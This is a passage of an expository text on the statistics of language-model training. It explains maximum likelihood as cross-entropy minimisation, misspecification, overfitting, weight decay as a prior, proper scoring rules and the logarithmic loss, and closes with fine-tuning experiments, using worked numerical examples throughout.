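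For a language model, the two-part code could be much longer than the prequential code. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters makes one pass through a trillion tokens, with an average loss of 3.2 bits per token during training and a final loss of 3.0. The two-part code needs 140 gigabytes for the parameters and 375 for the data, or 515 in total. The prequential code needs 400, only 25 more than the data takes under the final model. On a graph of the loss during training, this excess is the area between the curve and its final level.

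Finzi and colleagues use that area as an estimate of how much structure a model has extracted from its data. They call the underlying quantity epiplexity. Its definition considers all programs that can compute probabilities and generate samples within a time limit T, and picks the program P that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

where |P| is the program's length in bits and X is the whole dataset. Epiplexity is the length of the winning program. The second term, the expected code length of the data under that program, is the "time-bounded entropy", which counts everything that looks random to an observer with limited computing power.

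Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the area under the loss curve is only a heuristic for epiplexity. It is the difference between two code lengths, each of which may be longer than necessary, so it isn't a guaranteed upper bound on the information in the model. The argument also doesn't show that a program of that length would run within the time limit. So they also use a stricter method, which trains a "student" model on samples from a "teacher" and adds up the KL divergences between them, but takes two to ten times as long to run. The simple estimate was usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly ranked datasets in the same order.

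Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row in a cellular automaton after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, the loss fell almost at once and there was little to learn. Under rule 30, the loss never fell, because the outcome was effectively random for the model. Under rule 54, whose patterns are complicated but partly predictable, the loss kept falling slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

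## Why minimising cross-entropy is maximum likelihood

The parameters that give a dataset its shortest code also make the data most probable. Statisticians were choosing parameters this way, by maximum likelihood, decades before Shannon. On a training set, minimising cross-entropy is algebraically equivalent to maximising likelihood. Whether the chosen parameters also predict new data well depends on further assumptions, which sometimes fail.

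### Likelihood

A model with parameters θ assigns a probability to every possible dataset. The likelihood is this probability treated as a function of θ, with the data fixed at what was observed. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, defined the likelihood of a parameter value as proportional to the probability that, if the value were correct, "the totality of observations should be that observed". The maximum likelihood estimate, which Fisher called the optimum, is the value with the greatest likelihood.

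One of Fisher's examples is a population in which an unknown share θ are "successes". A sample with x successes and y failures has likelihood proportional to

$$\theta^x(1-\theta)^y$$

The log-likelihood is x log θ + y log(1 − θ), which is greatest when x/θ = y/(1 − θ), or θ = x/(x + y). If a coin lands heads three times in four tosses, the estimate of θ is 3/4. The observed sequence has a probability of about 0.105 if θ = 3/4 and 0.0625 if the coin is fair.

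These likelihoods are not probabilities of θ. The area under the likelihood curve in the coin example is 1/20, not 1. Turning the curve into a probability distribution over θ would require a prior, an assumption about which values were plausible before the tosses. Fisher used the word "likelihood" to distinguish it from probability. *What Did Fisher Mean by "Inverse Probability" in 1912–1922?* (Edwards, 1997) dates the method to 1912, Fisher's definition of "likelihood" to 1921 and the name "maximum likelihood" to 1922.

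### The identity

Suppose a dataset has n examples and the model treats them as independent, so that it multiplies their probabilities. Let c(x) be the number of times outcome x occurs. The empirical distribution, written p̂, gives x the probability c(x)/n. Taking the logarithm of the likelihood and grouping equal outcomes gives

$$\log L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_\theta(x_i) = \sum_x c(x)\log q_\theta(x) = n\sum_x \hat p(x)\log q_\theta(x) = -n\,H(\hat p, q_\theta)$$

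The logarithm is an increasing function and n is a constant, so the parameters that maximise L are exactly those that minimise the cross-entropy H(p̂, q).

The eight-word sample from the coding example illustrates the identity. The first word occurs four times, and the second and third occur twice each. The uniform model gives each word a probability of 1/4, so the likelihood is (1/4)⁸ = 2⁻¹⁶. The model that matches the sample frequencies has likelihood (1/2)⁴ · (1/4)⁴ = 2⁻¹². Dividing the exponents by −8 gives the two cross-entropies, 2 and 1.5 bits. By Gibbs' inequality with p̂ in place of p, no model that treats the words as independent and identically distributed can give this sample a probability above 2⁻¹².

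Programs work with the logarithm because the likelihood is too small to store. A text of 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 3 nats per token has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰³, and the usual 64-bit floating-point format can't represent a number that small.

The likelihood above is the probability of the words in the order they occurred. If only the counts were recorded, it would be multiplied by the number of possible orders, which is 420 for the eight words. This factor doesn't contain θ, so it changes the likelihood's value but not the estimate. Shlens (2014), in *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory*, shows that the logarithm of the factor, divided by n, approaches the entropy as n grows. The negative log-probability of the counts, divided by n, therefore approaches the KL divergence instead of the cross-entropy. For the uniform model, it is 0.91 bits per word with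 eight words and 0.58 with eighty in the same proportions, with a limit of 0.5.

### From the sample to the population

The identity holds for any data whatsoever, including data that somebody made up. It concerns p̂, however, and a developer cares about p. The link between them is the limit

$$-\frac{1}{n}\log L(\theta) = H(\hat p, q_\theta) \;\longrightarrow\; H(p, q_\theta)$$

For a fixed θ, the average loss on n examples from p has expected value H(p, q). If the examples are independent, the average also converges to H(p, q) as n grows, by the law of large numbers. The expected-value result doesn't require independence. *AIC and Cross Entropy* derives it for a time series whose values depend on one another, by treating the entire series as one draw from a distribution over series.

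But training chooses θ using the data, so the convergence has to be uniform, meaning that the difference between the two cross-entropies becomes small for all parameter values at once. In a review of a monograph by the econometrician Halbert White, Shalizi notes its emphasis on uniform laws of large numbers, which White uses for data that are dependent and not all from the same distribution.

Uniformity can fail when a model is flexible enough to act as a lookup table. If the sample is a million different documents, such a model can give each of them a probability of one in a million and everything else zero. Its training loss is about 20 bits per document, or 0.02 bits per token if the documents have 1,000 tokens each. No model can have a higher likelihood on this sample, yet the loss on a new document is infinite. The law of large numbers still holds for this model, since its average loss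 on fresh data is infinite, which matches its expected loss. But every sample has its own lookup table, so collecting more documents never rules out all such tables.

The data must also not depend on θ. A fixed corpus satisfies this, whereas text that the model itself writes during training doesn't.

### Documents, duplicates and repeated passes

The tokens of a document depend on one another, and the chain rule accounts for this dependence exactly, provided that n is the number of documents. Multiplying the probabilities of different documents treats the documents as independent, but often they aren't, since many pages come from the same website or discuss the same event. The identity still holds, but the average loss converges more slowly to its expected value. If documents came in groups of ten near-copies, the average loss over a million of them would fluctuate about as much as an average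 over 100,000 independent ones.

Training programs also cut long documents to fit the model's input. *The Statistical Compass* (Cui, 2026) discusses the same problem in medical studies, where a patient's record contains the time of an event or the time observation stopped, whichever came first. The likelihood has to be the probability of the record, not of the full history. For a truncated document, it is the total probability of all documents that begin with the observed tokens, which by the chain rule is the product of the token probabilities up to the cut. Adding an end-of-document token at the cut would wrongly train the model to expect documents to stop there. This reasoning assumes the position of the cut doesn't depend on the text after it.

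Duplicates are harder, because their effect depends on where they came from. Fisher thought every practical statistician must frequently ask, "Of what population is this a random sample?" A licence notice that appears on thousands of web pages is common on the web, so repeated copies estimate its frequency correctly. But if a crawler saves the same page three times, the extra copies distort the estimate. Suppose this fault triples every occurrence of the second word in the four-word example. The sample of eight becomes twelve, with counts 4, 6 and 2, and the maximum likelihood estimate is (1/3, 1/2, 1/6). The cross-entropy of this estimate under the true distribution is about 1.69 bits, compared with a minimum of 1.5, and a larger crawl with the same fault would converge to the same wrong estimate.

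Repeated passes over the data, called epochs, multiply the log-likelihood of every θ by the same number, so they don't change which θ maximises it. They give the optimiser more steps to approach that θ. From the second pass onwards, the training loss is no longer a useful estimate of H(p, q), because the model has already trained on everything it predicts.

### Labels and measurements

A classifier doesn't model its inputs. It gives probabilities q(y | x) to labels y, such as "spam", for an input x, such as an email. To write down the likelihood of the full data, let r(x) be any distribution over inputs that doesn't involve θ. Then

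$$-\log L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^n \log r(x_i) - \sum_{i=1}^n \log q_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The first sum is constant, so the choice of r is irrelevant and only the second needs minimising. For independent examples, dividing it by n gives an average that converges to

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot\mid x),\,q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Inputs that are common in the data therefore have more weight in the loss. Next-token prediction has the same form, with the preceding text as x and the next token as y.

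Software libraries usually describe this loss as the cross-entropy between the prediction and a "one-hot" target, which gives probability 1 to the observed label and 0 to the others. Toussaint (2024), in *Entropy, Information, Cross-Entropy, and ML as Minimal Description Length*, points out that this equals −log q(y | x), where y is the observed label. Although each one-hot target has zero entropy, the lowest possible average loss is the entropy of the labels given the input, which is zero only if the input determines the label. Suppose four people label the same email, and three choose "spam". If q is the predicted probability of spam, the total loss is −3 log q − log(1 − q). It is lowest at q = 3/4, where the average is 0.81 bits per label.

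When y is a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, the usual loss is the squared error. This too is a cross-entropy. Let the model's prediction be a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean f(x) and a fixed variance σ². Its surprisal, in nats, is

$$-\ln q_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{\big(y-f_\theta(x)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

The last term is constant and the factor 1/(2σ²) only rescales the loss, so minimising the average surprisal is the same as minimising the mean squared error. For a forecast of 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 3, an actual temperature of 23 has a surprisal of 0.5 + 2.02 = 2.52 nats. (As with any density, the figure depends on the unit of measurement.)

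Anyone who minimises squared error is therefore fitting a Gaussian, whether or not the errors follow one. Fisher described a bell-shaped curve, now called the Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so common that the mean of 100 observations is no more accurate than a single observation. Minimising squared error leads to the mean, so it is the wrong loss for such data, however well it is minimised. The median works well.

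### When no parameter setting is right

So far, p might have been among the distributions the model can represent. Usually it isn't, and statisticians then call the model misspecified. Because H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p || q), the parameters with the lowest cross-entropy are those with the lowest forward KL:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta D(p\,\|\,q_\theta)$$

This is what maximum likelihood estimates. De Leeuw (2011), in *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle*, recounts that Hirotugu Akaike made the connection in 1973. Akaike argued that the average log-likelihood ratio between the true distribution and a candidate converges to their KL divergence, so one can look for the closest candidate without knowing the true distribution. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked what happens to the estimator when the true distribution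 lies outside the family. *An information criterion for model selection with missing data via complete-data divergence* (2015) states White's answer that, under regularity conditions, the estimate converges with probability 1 to θ*. It also describes the maximum likelihood estimate geometrically as the projection of p̂ onto the family, and θ* as the projection of p.

Suppose that over pairs of consecutive days, the weather is sunny on both with probability 0.6, rainy on both with probability 0.2, and mixed with probability 0.1 for each order. The model assumes that the days are independent, each sunny with probability θ. Each pair contains 1.4 sunny days and 0.6 rainy ones on average, so the cross-entropy is

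$$H(p,q_\theta) = -1.4\log_2\theta - 0.6\log_2(1-\theta)$$

The cross-entropy is lowest at θ = 0.7, where it is about 1.763 bits. The entropy of the pairs is 1.571 bits, so the best independent model has an excess loss of 0.192 bits, however much data it trains on.

The fitted model gets the share of sunny days exactly right, but it gives two rainy days in a row a probability of 0.09, less than half the true value. White warns in the abstract that the limit may or may not be correct for the particular quantity of interest, and that the standard statistical tests become invalid. In this example, they are invalid because the independent model understates the standard error of the estimated share of sunny days. With 100 pairs, it implies a standard error of 0.032, but the true one is 0.040, since days in the same pair tend to agree and so carry less information than the model assumes.

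With a finite sample, maximum likelihood can often miss the distribution in the family that is closest to the truth in forward KL. Following an example in *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2023), suppose the family contains just two coins, one with a 25 per cent chance of heads and one with 75 per cent, while the real coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time. The 75 per cent coin is slightly closer in forward KL. But maximum likelihood picks whichever coin matches the majority of the tosses, so with 100 tosses it picks the 25 per cent coin about 38 per cent of the time.

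Outliers can move the KL-closest distribution a long way. If 99.9 per cent of measurements follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the rest lie near 10,000, the closest Gaussian with variance 1 has a mean of about 10, where there are almost no data. A sample of 100 measurements contains no outliers about 90 per cent of the time, and its mean is then close to 0. Park and colleagues conclude that the KL-closest distribution can be an undesirable target. They develop methods for estimating others, such as the member of the family closest in Hellinger distance, which a few extreme values barely affect.

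### Overfitting as a gap between two cross-entropies

Training lowers H(p̂, q), and the loss on new data is H(p, q). Overfitting is the growth of the gap between them. Suppose a sample of eight words from the four-word example has counts 5, 2 and 1 instead of 4, 2 and 2. The maximum likelihood model copies these frequencies. Its training loss is 1.30 bits, below the 1.5-bit entropy of p, while its loss on new data is 1.59 bits. Gibbs' inequality still holds, because the minimum training loss is the entropy of p̂, which is on average lower than the entropy of p.

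Akaike worked out the gap for models with few parameters and a lot of data. For a model with k parameters, the training loss is on average about k/(2n) nats below H(p, q_θ*), the loss of the best model in the family, and the loss on new data is on average about k/(2n) nats above it. Adding k/n to the training loss corrects for both differences. Multiplying by 2n then gives Akaike's information criterion, −2 log L + 2k, which statisticians use to compare models of different sizes.

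The correction is useless for large networks on small datasets. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) describes a language model with 336 million parameters trained repeatedly on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Akaike's formula would put the gap at 45 nats per token, although guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8 nats. The formula assumes that the likelihood has a single well-defined peak and that there is enough data for the estimate to lie close to it.

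Kim (2026), in *Information-Geometric Decomposition of Generalization Error in Unsupervised Learning*, splits the excess loss into three parts. Let S be the training set, q_S the model trained on it, and q* the closest member of the family to p. Let q̄ be the average of the trained models over all possible training sets. It is a geometric average: one averages the log-probabilities and rescales the result so that its probabilities sum to 1. Then

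$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[H(p,q_S)\big] = H(p) + \underbrace{D(p\,\|\,q^*)}_{\text{model error}} + \underbrace{D(q^*\,\|\,\bar q)}_{\text{data bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S\big[D(\bar q\,\|\,q_S)\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

The model error comes from the limits of the model family. The data bias is the distance between the best model in that family and the typical trained model, and the variance is how much trained models differ from one dataset to another.

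The weather example is small enough that we can compute every term. Suppose the independent model trains on a single pair of days and estimates θ as (sunny days + 1)/4. The estimate is 3/4, 1/2 or 1/4, with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The averaged model q̄ has θ ≈ 0.61.

| Part of the expected loss | Bits per pair of days |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the data | 1.571 |
| Model error | 0.192 |
| Data bias | 0.053 |
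| Variance | 0.263 |

The total is about 2.08 bits. More training data would shrink the data bias and the variance towards zero, but removing the model error would require a model in which the second day can depend on the first.

In Kim's example, the data have a true variance of 1 in every direction. The model uses the variance measured in the training set for some directions and a fixed value ε for the rest. Fitting more directions reduces the model error but increases the data bias, so an intermediate number is best unless ε is close to 1. If ε is close enough to 1, the best number is zero, which means the model does best without using the training data. With ten training examples per dimension, this happens when ε is above about 0.8.

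All three parts are guaranteed to be non-negative only for exponential families, in which the log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term. The independent weather model belongs to one, but Kim notes that most modern deep generative models don't. For those models, the data bias can still be defined as D(p || q̄) minus D(p || q*), and the three parts still add up to the total. But the data bias can be negative, because an average of several models may fit p better than any single member of the family.

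The gap opens when language models train on repeated data. In the Korean experiment, the loss on held-out text reached its minimum of 4.89 nats after about five epochs and rose to 7.61 by epoch 32, which raised perplexity from about 130 to about 2,000. Randomly replacing tokens during training reduced the rise from 2.73 to 2.04 nats. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracks another run with limited data for 100 epochs. The loss reached its minimum at epoch 16 and later climbed well above its level after one epoch.

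Repeating the training text a few times is harmless when there is enough of it. In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), loss fell throughout training with four passes over the data, but models trained mainly on next-token prediction overfitted with 128 passes. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. Their validation loss also eventually rose at every model size, though later when there was more unique text.

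A developer who stops the Korean run at epoch five is choosing not to maximise the likelihood. The later parameters have a higher likelihood on the training set but are worse models of Korean.

### Priors as penalties

Another way to hold back from the maximum is to give some parameter values a head start. Let π(θ) be a prior distribution over the parameters. By Bayes' rule, the probability of θ given the data is proportional to L(θ)π(θ). Taking minus the logarithm and dropping the constant, the most probable θ is the one that minimises

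$$n\,H(\hat p,q_\theta) - \log\pi(\theta)$$

The prior has become a penalty added to the loss. It plays the same role as the L(θ) bits that a two-part code uses to describe the parameters. In the weather example, the estimate (sunny days + 1)/4 comes from a prior proportional to θ(1 − θ), which favours values near the middle. After two sunny days, maximum likelihood gives θ = 1, while the penalised estimate is 3/4.

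For neural networks, the usual choice is a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance τ² for every parameter. After division by n, the objective in nats is

$$H(\hat p,q_\theta) + \frac{1}{2n\tau^2}\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

Under plain gradient descent, the penalty shrinks every parameter by a fixed fraction at each step, hence the name weight decay. The optimisers used for language models rescale the gradient separately for each parameter, so weight decay no longer corresponds exactly to a fixed prior.

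The factor 1/n means that the same prior requires stronger weight decay on a smaller dataset, and that repeated epochs shouldn't count as extra data. Results from small-data training agree with this, at least in the direction of the effect. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) found that the common default weight decay of 0.1 didn't prevent overfitting in next-token models trained for many epochs, and that results improved steadily as weight decay rose to 0.5.

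Fisher objected to estimates of this kind because the most probable parameter value depends on the scale used to measure the parameter. If all values of θ were equally plausible beforehand, the most probable value for the coin that landed heads three times in four is 3/4. The same coin can also be described by an angle φ with sin φ = 2θ − 1, a scale that Fisher used. The same beliefs, expressed as a density over φ, peak at the angle corresponding to θ = 0.7. The maximum likelihood estimate is 3/4 on both scales.

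Weight decay has the same defect. In many networks, one can double the weights and biases of one layer and halve the weights of the next without changing any output. This changes the penalty but not the likelihood, so the penalty depends partly on how engineers happened to write the network down. They still use weight decay because it can reduce the loss on new data.

### Zeros and spikes

Sometimes the maximum is not a sensible estimate. Suppose the fourth word in the example has a probability of 0.001 instead of zero. A sample of 80 words omits it about 92 per cent of the time, and maximum likelihood then gives it probability zero, which makes the loss on new data infinite. A sample of any size could omit the word, so the expected loss of the unpenalised estimate is infinite at every sample size. Adding one to each count would give the missing word a probability of 1/84 and a surprisal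 of 6.4 bits.

Park and colleagues show that the KL-closest distribution can be a strange choice when the family doesn't contain the true distribution. Suppose the family contains only a fair coin and a coin that never lands heads, and the real coin lands heads with probability 1 in 10,000. Because the real coin can land heads, the forward KL to the second coin is infinite, so the fair coin is the closest member of the family. But about 90 per cent of samples of 1,000 tosses contain no heads, and for those samples maximum likelihood chooses the coin that never lands heads, which for most purposes is also the better description of the real coin.

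A softmax output never assigns a probability of exactly zero, but the likelihood can still lack a maximum. If the fourth word is missing from the sample, lowering its score always raises the likelihood a little, so no finite score is best. The optimiser keeps lowering the score, ever more slowly, until someone stops it or a penalty offsets the gain from lowering it further.

Densities have the opposite problem. The probability of a token is at most 1, so its surprisal can't be negative. A density has no upper limit. Suppose a model of continuous measurements is an equal mixture of two Gaussians. One has mean 0 and variance 1, and the other has an adjustable mean and standard deviation σ. Centre the second on the first data point, x₁. Then

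$$\ln L \;\ge\; \ln\frac{1}{2\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} + \sum_{i=2}^{n}\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x_i^2/2}\right)$$

The sum doesn't involve σ, and the first term grows without limit as σ shrinks. Each tenfold reduction in σ adds 2.3 nats, however badly the model fits the other data points. The likelihood therefore has no maximum, and training can drift towards a spike on a single data point. The spike doesn't help on new data, because under a continuous distribution another measurement has zero probability of landing exactly there. A regression network that predicts its own variance has the same problem. Squared error avoids it by holding the variance fixed. The usual remedies are a lower limit on σ or a prior that penalises very small values.

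## Why the penalty is a logarithm

A word missing from the training sample can make the loss infinite only because surprisal has no upper limit. Some other penalties have one, such as 1 − q(x), which never exceeds 1, where q(x) is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The argument for surprisal starts from two requirements: honest forecasts should have the lowest expected penalty, and the penalty should depend only on q(x). With three or more possible outcomes, the logarithm is essentially the only penalty that meets both.

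### Honest forecasts

A scoring rule S(x, q) is the penalty for announcing the distribution q when x then occurs. If outcomes follow p, the expected penalty is

$$S(p,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,S(x,q)$$

The rule is proper if the honest forecast, q = p, always minimises this penalty, and strictly proper if no other forecast does. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the idea back at least to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good, who also proposed the logarithmic score.

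The penalty 1 − q(x) is not proper. In the four-word example, where p = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0), the honest forecast q = p gives the word that occurs an average probability of ½ · ½ + ¼ · ¼ + ¼ · ¼ = 0.375, so the expected penalty is 0.625. Assigning probability 1 to the first word lowers the expected penalty to 0.5, even though this forecast rules out two words that each occur a quarter of the time.

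Surprisal is strictly proper by Gibbs' inequality. So is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It adds up the squared errors over all outcomes, counting the outcome that occurred as 1 and the others as 0. Its expected value is

$$1-\sum_x p(x)^2 + \sum_x \big(p(x)-q(x)\big)^2$$

and only the last term depends on the forecast. The table gives the expected penalties for four forecasts of the next word.

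| Forecast | 1 − q(x) | Brier | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0) | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1.5 |
| Uniform: (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Lopsided: (0.5, 0.49, 0.01, 0) | 0.625 | 0.74 | 2.42 |
| First word only: (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score and surprisal rank the same forecast first but order the others differently. The lopsided forecast does better than the uniform one on the Brier score but worse on surprisal, which heavily penalises it for giving only 1 per cent to a word that occurs a quarter of the time. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, makes the general point that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently. No language model is perfect, so the choice of proper rule can change how models rank.

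Many penalties make an honest forecast optimal, and a single construction produces nearly all of them. It starts with any concave function H of a distribution, such as entropy. For each forecast q, there is a flat surface that touches the graph of H at q. The penalty for outcome x is the height of this surface at the distribution where x is certain. Because the surface is flat, the expected penalty under p is its height at p. Because H is concave, the surface never passes below the graph, so the expected penalty is at least H(p), and it equals H(p) when the forecast is honest, meaning q = p.

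If H is Shannon's entropy, the construction gives surprisal, and the gap between the surface and the graph is the KL divergence. If H is 1 − Σ p², it gives the Brier score, and the gap is the squared distance between p and q. John McCarthy stated the result in 1956. Gneiting and Raftery prove a rigorous version of Leonard Savage's 1971 form of it.

### Only what happened

Surprisal uses only the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred, a property called locality. The Brier score lacks this property because it uses every probability in the forecast. When there are more than two possible outcomes, the logarithm is the only proper scoring rule that is local.

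To see why, suppose the penalty is f(q(x)) for some smooth function f. Start from the honest forecast and move a tiny amount of probability ε from outcome b to outcome a. The expected penalty changes by approximately

$$\varepsilon\,\Big[p(a)\,f'\big(p(a)\big) - p(b)\,f'\big(p(b)\big)\Big]$$

If the bracket were not zero, moving probability in one direction or the other would lower the expected penalty, so reporting the true probabilities would not minimize it. Therefore u f′(u) = v f′(v) for any two probabilities u and v that can belong to different outcomes of the same distribution.

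With three outcomes, u and v can be any positive numbers that add up to less than 1, since the third outcome takes the rest. Two larger numbers, such as 0.9 and 0.8, can't belong to the same distribution, but each can appear alongside 0.05, which links them. Therefore u f′(u) has the same value for every u. Calling that value −λ and integrating gives

$$f(u) = -\lambda \ln u + \text{constant}$$

The factor λ must be positive, and it only sets the unit. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2011) states the result with an added constant that may differ from one outcome to another. For example, a fixed penalty added whenever it rains doesn't depend on the forecast, so it gives the forecaster no reason to change the forecast.

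The argument fails with two outcomes, because v is always 1 − u. The penalty (1 − u)², half the Brier score, then passes the test because u(1 − u) is the same for u and 1 − u. A spam filter could therefore use many local penalties, but a language model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens can't.

Statisticians usually cite Bernardo's *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979) for the theorem. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* credits an earlier version to Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill in 1966, and shows that f need not be smooth as long as it is strictly decreasing.

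McCutcheon uses an example to argue that a penalty should be local. Someone tosses a possibly biased coin. If it lands heads, the experiment ends. If it lands tails, they roll a die that may also be biased. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7. Amy gives 0.1 to "tails, then a six" and 0.2 to "tails, then another number", while Beatrice gives 0.15 to each. If the coin lands heads, Amy's Brier penalty is 0.14 and Beatrice's is 0.135, so Amy does worse because of her opinion about a die that nobody rolled. Their surprisals are equal because both gave heads the same probability.

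Locality also has a drawback. Gneiting and Raftery report that atmospheric scientists prefer rules that give credit for near misses, such as a high probability for 21 degrees when the temperature turns out to be 22. Surprisal gives no such credit, so a language model that assigns high probability to "sofa" is penalized no less for it when the text has "couch".

Unlike surprisal, the Brier score doesn't add up over successive events. McCutcheon illustrates this with two forecasters who predict rain in New York and Tokyo, treating the cities as independent. The first gives rain a probability of 1/2 in each city, and the second gives it 1/3 in New York and 4/5 in Tokyo. It rains in both cities.

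| Penalty | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, city by city | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Brier score on the four joint outcomes | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Surprisal in bits, either way | 2 | 1.91 |

The second forecaster has the better squared error when each city is scored separately, but the worse one when the joint outcomes are scored. Surprisal gives the same result either way. For a language model, the Brier score of a single token is easy to compute because softmax already produces the whole distribution, and *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) treats it as an alternative training loss. The Brier score of a document would require the probabilities of all possible documents.

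### The gambler's reason

John Kelly of Bell Labs found another reason for the logarithm. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, wanted to give Shannon's theory a meaning that didn't depend on codes, and chose a gambler who reinvests all winnings. Suppose the gambler puts a fraction b(x) of the available money on each outcome x, and a winning dollar returns o(x) dollars. Capital is multiplied by b(x)o(x) whenever x occurs. Over many independent bets its growth rate, in doublings per bet, approaches

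$$G = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\big[b(x)\,o(x)\big] = \sum_x p(x)\log_2 o(x) - H(p,b)$$

The first term doesn't depend on how the gambler divides the money, so the best division is the one with the lowest cross-entropy, b = p. Any other division falls short of the best growth rate by exactly D(p || b). The gambler can ignore the odds when dividing the money if the bookmaker takes no cut.

Suppose a bookmaker pays four dollars for every dollar bet on the correct word in the four-word example. A gambler who bets in proportion to p has a growth rate of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which typically turns one dollar into about 32 after ten bets. A gambler who spreads the money evenly always gets back the amount staked. Betting everything on the first word gives the highest expected return on a single bet, 4 · 0.5 = 2 dollars per dollar, compared with 4 · 0.375 = 1.50 for proportional betting. But the chance of having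 any money left after ten such bets is 1 in 1,024.

The same averages, 0.5 and 0.375, made 1 − q(x) improper, so this penalty suits some gamblers. In Kelly's example, a man's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, so he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. The logarithm is right for a gambler who reinvests because his capital is a product of returns, just as the likelihood of a text is a product of token probabilities.

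### No limit on the penalty

If a model gives a mislabelled token a probability of one in a million, the logarithmic penalty is 13.8 nats, while the Brier penalty could not exceed 2. Shuford and his colleagues, who had proved the logarithm's uniqueness, thought the lack of a limit made the logarithmic rule unusable for marking exams, since no teacher can give a student a score of minus infinity. The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that the rule makes it "an unforgivable sin" to give probability zero to something merely very improbable. He also thought it too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities, because there is rarely a good reason to choose 10⁻⁵ over 10⁻¹⁰.

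McCutcheon replies that even an event forecast at one in a trillion adds only about 40 bits to the loss when it happens, and that underestimating the probability of events hardly affects the average loss if they really are rare. If a coin lands on its edge once in 100,000 tosses and a forecaster says once in ten billion, the excess loss is about 0.0001 nats per toss. A forecaster who really believed an event had probability zero would accept any bet against it, at any odds, and would lose if the event happened.

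This defence works less well for data with many errors. If one token in a hundred is wrong, and the model gives each wrong token a probability of one in a million, the errors add 0.138 nats to the average loss. Training will then raise the probabilities of the wrong tokens. That is correct if the aim is to match the data, errors included, but a developer may want the model to ignore the errors.

The effect on training is less extreme than the penalty suggests. Training changes the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities, and the slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score has size

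$$1-q \;\text{ for } -\ln q, \qquad q(1-q) \;\text{ for } 1-q$$

The gradient of the logarithmic loss with respect to this score therefore never exceeds 1 in magnitude, however large the loss. But it is close to 1 for every token the model gave a low probability, whether the label is wrong or the model has not yet learned to predict it. One mislabelled token with a probability of one in a million has about as large a gradient as a hundred correct tokens at 0.99 combined. If the loss were 1 − q, the mislabelled token's gradient would be about one millionth.

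### Fine-tuning without the logarithm

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples, usually prompts paired with good responses. Since 2025 several groups have tried replacing the logarithm at this stage. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, ran the broadest comparison, with eight base models and 27 benchmarks in seven subject areas. Their losses have the form

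$$\frac{1-q^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

which approaches −ln q as α goes to zero and equals 1 − q when α = 1. Only the limit is proper. For α between 0 and 1, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is proportional to p raised to the power 1/(1 − α), which exaggerates the differences in p. In the four-word example, α = ½ favours (2/3, 1/6, 1/6, 0), and α = 1 favours certainty about the first word.

The main comparison was between −ln q and 1 − q. In the table, the probability column gives the average probability that the model assigned, before fine-tuning, to the tokens of the training responses. The other columns give average benchmark scores in per cent for maths and medicine, and the share of exact answers for the puzzles. In the puzzles, the model must read words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters.

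| Task and model | Probability | Before | −ln q | 1 − q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Maths, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medicine, Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.5 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

The 1 − q loss clearly outperformed the logarithm in maths, where the models already predicted the responses well. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the logarithm lowered its score on problems from AIME 2024, an American maths competition, from 6.0 to 2.7 per cent. The two losses performed nearly equally well in medicine. On the puzzles, the model learned only when trained with the logarithm.

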